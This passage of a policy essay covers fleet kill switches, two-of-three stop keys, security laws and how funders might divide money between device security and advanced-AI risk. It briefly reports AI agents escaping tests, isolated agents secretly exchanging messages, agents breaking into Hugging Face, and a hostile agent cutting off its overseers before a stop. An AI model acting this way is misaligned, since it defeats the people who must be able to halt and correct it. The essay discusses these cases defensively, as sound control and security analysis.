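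Ruter runs about 300 Yutong buses, and anyone able to stop them all remotely could strand a large part of Oslo on a Monday morning. Without a remote stop, however, a fault or a false update that affected every bus would be harder to contain. Today each bus has a driver who can brake, so Ruter loses little by having no remote stop. If the buses were driverless, a remote stop might be the only way to halt them, but a malicious one would leave 300 buses in the road with nobody aboard to move them. Ruter expects the risk to grow as buses become more autonomous.

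The bus has only one route from the outside to its critical functions, which makes that route easy to block. Ruter began putting in ways to isolate the bus and to delay incoming signals until its staff could see what an update contained, rather than simply cutting the connection. The delay also gives attackers more time. If a fix normally takes 30 days to reach customers, a week of inspection gives them 37 days to use the flaw. The other bus in the test, a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands, avoided the problem because it couldn't receive updates over the air, but electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) notes that it therefore has to get its fixes some other way. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card doesn't solve the security problem.

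### Two keys out of three

An operator can reduce both dangers by sharing the stop command among several people. Suppose one manager holds the only key that can stop a fleet. An attacker has a 5% chance of getting the key in a given year, and there is a 90% chance at any moment that the manager can be reached and can use it. Now suppose three people hold separate keys with the same odds, and the fleet stops only if at least two of them agree.

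Requiring two of the three keys makes the fleet both harder to hijack and easier to stop. If the three holders are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. The chance that at least two holders can respond in an emergency is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%.

| Who can stop the fleet | Chance that an attacker can | Chance that the operator can |
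|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| All three together | 0.0125% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three key holders to approve a stop isn't always best. Letting any one holder stop the fleet reduces missed stops but makes malicious ones about twenty times as likely. Suppose an attacker who can stop the fleet always does so once, and the fleet needs an emergency stop once every ten years. Letting any one holder stop it is then better only if missing a needed stop does more than about 50 times as much harm as a malicious stop. That seems unlikely for buses with drivers but might be true of armed drones.

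The operator can also make a malicious stop less harmful. A delivery robot could roll clear of a railway crossing before it halts, and the grid operator's stop command could switch control to the older dispatch program instead of leaving the power stations without instructions.

All of these figures assume that each holder's risk is independent of the others', which can easily stop being true. The three holders may use the same brand of security key, log in through the same company or answer to the same boss. If each still has a 5% chance of losing control of a key, but that now includes a 2% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all three at once, the attacker's chance rises from 0.725% to about 2.3%. If the keys were always compromised together, it would be 5%, and the two extra holders would add no protection against theft.

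Availability suffers in the same way. If half of each holder's 10% downtime comes from network failures that cut off all three, the chance of being able to stop the fleet falls from 97.2% to about 94.2%. Even that figure is probably too high, because holders may be hardest to reach when they are most needed. An attacker who has planned a hijacking, or an AI agent working against its operator, has a reason to cut the holders' connections first.

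AI agents raise the same issue when they act as the key-holders. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Three copies of one model would be a poor choice, since an argument that persuades one copy would probably persuade them all. Separating the copies doesn't guarantee that they decide independently, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages.

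An operator also has to decide what happens when the stop system breaks. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system instead of letting it run. He also proposes that autonomous robots should need regular permission from human-controlled equipment to keep running, with the check built into their hardware. A robot that escaped or was stolen would then stop by itself. But an attacker could halt a healthy fleet by blocking the permissions, without stealing a key. The October practices create a similar weakness, since The Vanguard USA reports that they call for shutdown policies when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. An intruder who couldn't send a stop command might still be able to trigger a shutdown by breaking a monitor.

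Ordinary outages would cause stops too. If two of the three holders had to renew a fleet's permission every day, and could do so 97.2% of the time, the fleet would miss about ten renewals a year. Stopping only after three missed days in a row would reduce accidental stops to fewer than one per century if the outages were independent. But a stolen or misbehaving robot could then keep going for up to three days.

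Restarting raises a harder conflict. An operator wants its buses moving again within minutes after a false alarm or a malicious stop, but it should restart slowly after stopping an AI system that was working against it, because copies of the system may remain on other computers. Gruetzemacher would keep restrictions in place until people had verified that the threat was gone, and the October practices would have operators test their monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents. These precautions make sense against a hostile AI, but they also let a thief who stops a fleet once keep it idle for longer.

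### Locks that keep out the wrong people

Security measures that restrict who may control a device can also restrict its owner. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that some Finnish bus companies have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network. Some owners want to keep Yutong out of their buses, but they also rely on the company when one breaks down. Helsinki's transport authority, which would reportedly use its buses to evacuate people in an emergency, says that disconnecting them disables the remote diagnostic system and may affect warranty repairs.

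If a delivery robot has pinned someone against a wall, a firefighter can't wait for two of three managers to approve a shutdown. A cut-off switch on the robot's body would let her stop it immediately. A thief could press the switch too, but he would have to walk up to each robot, so he couldn't use it to stop the whole fleet at once. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar measure for power plants, a physical shutdown under human control that a cyberattack alone can't bypass.

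Outside inspectors need to see inside a device more than they need to stop it, so a physical switch doesn't solve their problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to take a robot apart and get past its protections to find Unitree's shared keys. Stronger protections would have kept thieves from the keys for longer, but they might also have kept the researchers from warning anyone. Ruter had an easier job because the systems in its bus were only loosely connected. It expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure, and they will probably be harder to inspect too.

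Giving inspectors the right to read but not change a device's software and records would remove much of this conflict, but not all of it, because some records are dangerous to share. The October practices call for AI laboratories to work with independent outside auditors and to preserve a model's weights when an investigation requires it. A laboratory that keeps a misbehaving model as evidence has one more copy to guard, and the prompts in its logs may contain customers' secrets. The laboratory could let auditors examine the model and logs on its own computers, but the auditors would then have to trust that it was showing them everything.

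## How to divide attention and money

Auditors, spare key-holders and engineers who practise running a grid by hand all cost money, so an organisation that pays for one has less left for the others. Public debate about such choices has mostly been about whether to prioritise present harms or future catastrophe. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, described battles between factions: some people worried about far-future dangers, some worried about the chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and some mainly interested in revenue. People have proposed at least four different ways to set priorities.

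### Four answers and the reasons for them

The security technologist Bruce Schneier is probably the best-known advocate of dealing with present security first. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) quotes his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" than about the technologies leading up to it. He argued that most of the dangers of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers, and he expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. But he worried that computers now act physically on the world and are open to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every device of the same type.

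He has kept this order of priorities, but his reasons have changed. He put device security first in 2018 because runaway AI seemed a distant worry, whereas by 2026 he put defence first because he doubted that anyone could enforce limits on the models. AIwire (2017) quoted him as worrying about "near term precursor risks" and not about AI taking over the world. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then explained that he didn't expect AI to cause extinction and regretted overlooking that word. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he wrote *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), whose subtitle calls attempts at control futile and tells policymakers to turn to defence. He argues that regulation would have to be global and that this "feels like an impossible prospect" (quoted in the Berkman Klein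 Center's summary of the essay, 2026).

Schneier has also written about what agents try to do. His list of his 2026 essays includes a July proposal, written with Barath Raghavan, for a "Genie coefficient" that would measure the gap between what people ask an AI system to do and the unspoken assumptions about how it should do it. The proposal is closer to alignment research than to device security.

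The case for putting advanced AI first starts from the size of the possible loss. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give two examples of institutions that reasoned this way. The funder Open Philanthropy said that, all else equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply, and a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute focused openly on extreme risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the underlying principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology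 that might endanger all of humanity, Price suggests a very crude upper limit based on commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

Price's principle helps people decide what to take seriously, but not how much to spend on it. A fire brigade should have a plan for a reactor fire and still spend most of its budget on kitchen fires. Putting advanced AI first also requires believing that money spent now would lower the risk. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, doubted this in 2015, when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. His comparison fits poorly now, because researchers can run experiments on agents that break out of tests, as Anthropic did.

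Another reason is timing, because nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way of checking what a model is trying to do, whereas a camera maker can stop using shared passwords in its next product. If finding one takes 15 years and dangerous systems arrive in 10, people who wait for clear signs of danger will start too late. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that Bostrom's argument for concern about superintelligence never assumed that it was close. But long lead times also weaken the case somewhat, since research that finishes after dangerous systems arrive may prevent nothing.

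Others would start with measures that serve both purposes. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's problems could use forecasting by people who study long-term risks. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas) borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. For example, a bank that fears thieves and a researcher who fears escaped agents can both support strict limits on where a computer may connect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely, or leave people less able to respond to them, by feeding an arms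 race between states or weakening information security.

The two groups will agree most easily on network limits, logs and patches, and least easily on whether to study models that might hide their aims, because one group may think there is nothing to study. A coalition that funds only what all its members support might therefore never fund that research.

Prunkl and Whittlestone would drop the division into near-term and long-term altogether. They argue that it mixes four separate questions:

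- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

The example of the control room whose engineers retire shows why this matters. The software exists or nearly exists, but the effects are uncertain, could last for decades, and could range from expensive to disastrous. Someone who sorted problems into "present harm" and "future catastrophe" would probably leave this one out of both categories. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the lasting effects of ordinary AI for this reason.

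Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also reject the division. They worry that tying AI safety to extinction drives away researchers who don't share that concern and creates resistance to sensible precautions. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. However, their search terms included "robust", which would bring in many papers on noisy data, and they left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on advanced AI appears. The search also ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that a broad field exists, but the proportions are weak evidence of which parts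 need money.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety and judge each project on its merits. That seems right, and it would stop a funder from rejecting a good project because of its label. But the funder would still have to compare a project that is certain to prevent small harms with one that might prevent an enormous harm.

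### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes its claim that such talk draws attention away from real problems and helps technology companies avoid regulation. This could mean that ordinary people stop caring about present harms when they hear about extinction, or that legislators and funders move time and money away from those harms. Researchers have tested the claim about ordinary people fairly well.

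Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

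The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
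| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the claim of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so "no effect" would be too dismissive a summary. But the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The estimate and uncorrected p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore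 strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people dismiss bias, misinformation and job losses.

The experiments can't show what happens to budgets. A participant can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten without giving anything up, but a ministry that can afford only one more inspector has to choose where to send her. The experiments also tested members of the public immediately after they read five headlines, rather than officials who had heard such arguments for years. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments and calls the distraction claim simply untrue, which goes further than the data. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

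To test the claim about money, researchers would have to track grants, staff numbers and parliamentary time before and after a burst of attention to catastrophe, and compare them with those in similar fields that got no such attention. Without that comparison, nobody should be confident either way. Warnings of catastrophe may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about more immediate harms such as losing their jobs. If they are right, campaigners may get more done about advanced AI by talking about its more immediate effects.

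### How laws and funders already divide the work

Public funders had separated the two problems before most of the current laws applied. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, a military research agency, funded that research under a different programme. Nuclear treaties similarly separate accidents from sabotage. Qi and colleagues worry less about the division than about work that each side assumes the other is doing. For example, academics might ask for "AI safety" rules that they intend to cover security, while legislators write narrower ones.

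Four laws divide the subject in roughly the same way. The table lists the main duties they impose, with the EU dates set in the laws' texts.

| Law | Scope | Duties against outsiders | Duties about the system's own behaviour | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with a data connection | Secure default settings, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | None specific to AI | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
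| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | Connected products for consumers | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a published update period | None | From 29 April 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including many robots | Protection against corrupted signals and foreseeable malicious attempts | Limits on machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | From 20 January 2027 |
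| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Models that companies place on the EU market | Cybersecurity for the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | From 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later |

The British law bans the kind of shared password that Mirai relied on. It is less clear whether the law covers the shared encryption keys in Unitree's robots, and it doesn't cover robots sold only to businesses. It also makes companies publish how long they will provide security updates, but doesn't set a minimum. The Cyber Resilience Act normally requires at least five years of support. It also gives makers 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning after they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Cars, buses and medical devices mostly come under separate rules.

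The Machinery Regulation comes closest to treating hijacking and uninstructed action as one problem. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, it must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These duties would cover both a stranger driving the pharmacy's robot into traffic and the planner taking it over a railway. It is debatable, though, whether a planner counts as self-evolving if it stopped learning before the maker sold it.

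The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

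These laws still don't cover some problems. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test of models, including one OpenAI had not released, and the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the market. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to disclose the breach to the public or even a government. People learned of it because both companies chose to do so. The railway trip could also go unreported. It involves no exploited flaw, so the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour rule wouldn't apply, and if nobody got hurt, it probably wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act.

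Gradual delegation gets the least attention. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which include some systems that help run electricity supplies, call for human oversight. But none of the four laws makes an operator prove that its staff could run the grid without the software.

### An allocation with invented numbers

Suppose a funder can pay for three kinds of work. Device-only work, such as replacing old cameras, prevents 10 units of present harm for each unit of money. Shared work, such as limiting what accounts and agents can reach, prevents 7 units of present harm, plus 40 units of future harm if the threat from advanced AI is real. Advanced-AI work, such as checking models for hidden aims, prevents 60 units of future harm if the threat is real, but no present harm. Let *c* be the probability that the threat is real. The expected benefits are 10 for device-only work, 7 + 40*c*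 for shared work and 60*c* for advanced-AI work.

Shared work beats device-only work when 7 + 40*c* is more than 10, which happens when *c* is above 0.075. Advanced-AI work beats shared work when 60*c* is more than 7 + 40*c*, which happens when *c* is above 0.35. Shared work is therefore best when *c* is between 0.075 and 0.35.

| Probability that the threat is real | Device-only | Shared | Advanced-AI |
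|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **10** | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | **11** | 6 |
| 0.20 | 10 | **15** | 12 |
| 0.30 | 10 | **19** | 18 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 27 | **30** |

Someone who puts the probability at 0.10 and someone who puts it at 0.30 should both fund shared work, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. This is a numerical example of Stix and Maas's agreement. Shared work is a fairly safe compromise even when people disagree more widely. It falls 2.2 units short of the best choice at a probability of 0.02 and 3 units short at 0.50, where device-only work would fall 20 units short.

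The result depends heavily on the invented values. If the possible future harm were ten times larger, so that shared work prevented 400 units of it and advanced-AI work 600, both thresholds would be a tenth as large. Shared work would be best only between 0.0075 and 0.035, and anyone who put the probability at 0.10 should fund advanced-AI work, which is the strongest case for the argument from larger stakes. Ng's doubt supports the opposite conclusion. With the original harm values, if advanced-AI work is so hard to do usefully that it would prevent fewer than 47 units, shared work is better at every probability. A funder therefore needs to estimate both how well the research works and how bad the catastrophe would be.

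The figure for present harm is uncertain too. Qi and colleagues point out that past accident rates are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker who controls the conditions can trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time. A funder who relies on accident records might therefore greatly undervalue device-only work.

The first grant to find shared keys in robots will probably expose the worst cases, and the tenth will find much less. So far we have ignored this and assumed that every unit of money is equally useful, which is why the best option took the whole budget. Suppose now that each further unit spent on one kind of work prevents half as much harm as the previous unit, and that the funder has six units to spend. It should spend each unit on the kind of work where that unit will prevent the most harm.

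| Probability that the threat is real | Best use of six units if benefits stay constant | Best use if benefits halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 device-only | 3 device-only, 3 shared |
| 0.20 | 6 shared | 2 of each |
| 0.50 | 6 advanced-AI | 1 device-only, 2 shared, 3 advanced-AI |

At a probability of 0.20, the successive purchases prevent 15, 12, 10, 7.5, 6 and 5 units of harm, or 55.5 in total. Putting all six purchases into shared work would prevent about 29.5. Because benefits diminish, a mixed budget works better, and people with quite different beliefs choose budgets that partly overlap.

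Past spending also matters. If others had already bought three units of device-only work, the next unit would prevent only 1.25 units of harm, and the funder should probably spend nothing more on it for now. The example also assumes that the three kinds of work never prevent the same harm, but good limits on what an account can reach would make some device-only repairs less valuable. That overlap would shift money away from both the limits and the repairs. A few projects prevent almost no harm until they are complete. For example, training four engineers does little for an operator that needs 14 to run its grid by hand.

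### What four actors should do first

**Device makers** should remove every secret that would give an attacker access to all their products. That means a different password and different keys for each unit, and an update-signing key that no employee can use alone. This recommendation rests on the argument about class breaks, which Mirai and Unitree's shared keys illustrate, and doesn't depend on any belief about advanced AI. Without legal duties, makers will probably do too little of this, because buyers can't check it. Robot makers should next build speed and location limits into the motor controller, where they also restrain the robot's own planner.

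**Infrastructure operators** should switch off their automated systems in a planned drill to find out how long they can manage without them. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says organisations should know whether they can spot an AI system operating inside their network and shut it down fast. A grid operator should also know whether it can keep supplying power after the shutdown. The drill comes first because being able to operate manually helps against intruders, misbehaving agents and gradual delegation to software. If the drill goes badly, the operator will know which skills to pay for, and it should not give its software more authority until a later drill goes well.

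**AI developers** should secure the places where they train and test their agents before giving those agents harder hacking tasks. Escape is a required step in many accounts of loss of control, and holes in a training environment may teach agents to look for more. OpenAI's president, Brockman, says in *The Defender's Window* that the company designs its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. What happened in July gives outsiders reason to ask how independent those controls are. Developers should also keep some of their budget for research on what their models are trying to do. They can rerun their own models with altered evidence and change how they train them, which the pharmacy and the grid operator can't do. If developers neglect this research, others can only partly make up for it.

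**Governments** should require AI developers to report control incidents and serious near misses, including those in internal tests, to a public body that can warn others. People can learn from small failures only if they hear about them, and the October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies leaves reporting to the companies. The requirement would be useful whether the probability of a future catastrophe is 2% or 50%, because the organisations that agents break into need the warning today. It would also help without worldwide adoption, so Schneier's objection that regulation has to be global doesn't apply. A report from a company in California helps defenders in Oslo even if a company elsewhere reports nothing, whereas a rule meant to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands fails if one country ignores it. The next priority is public funding, which should go first to work that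 companies have little reason to fund, such as independent checks on models and paid practice for the engineers who may one day have to run the grid by hand.
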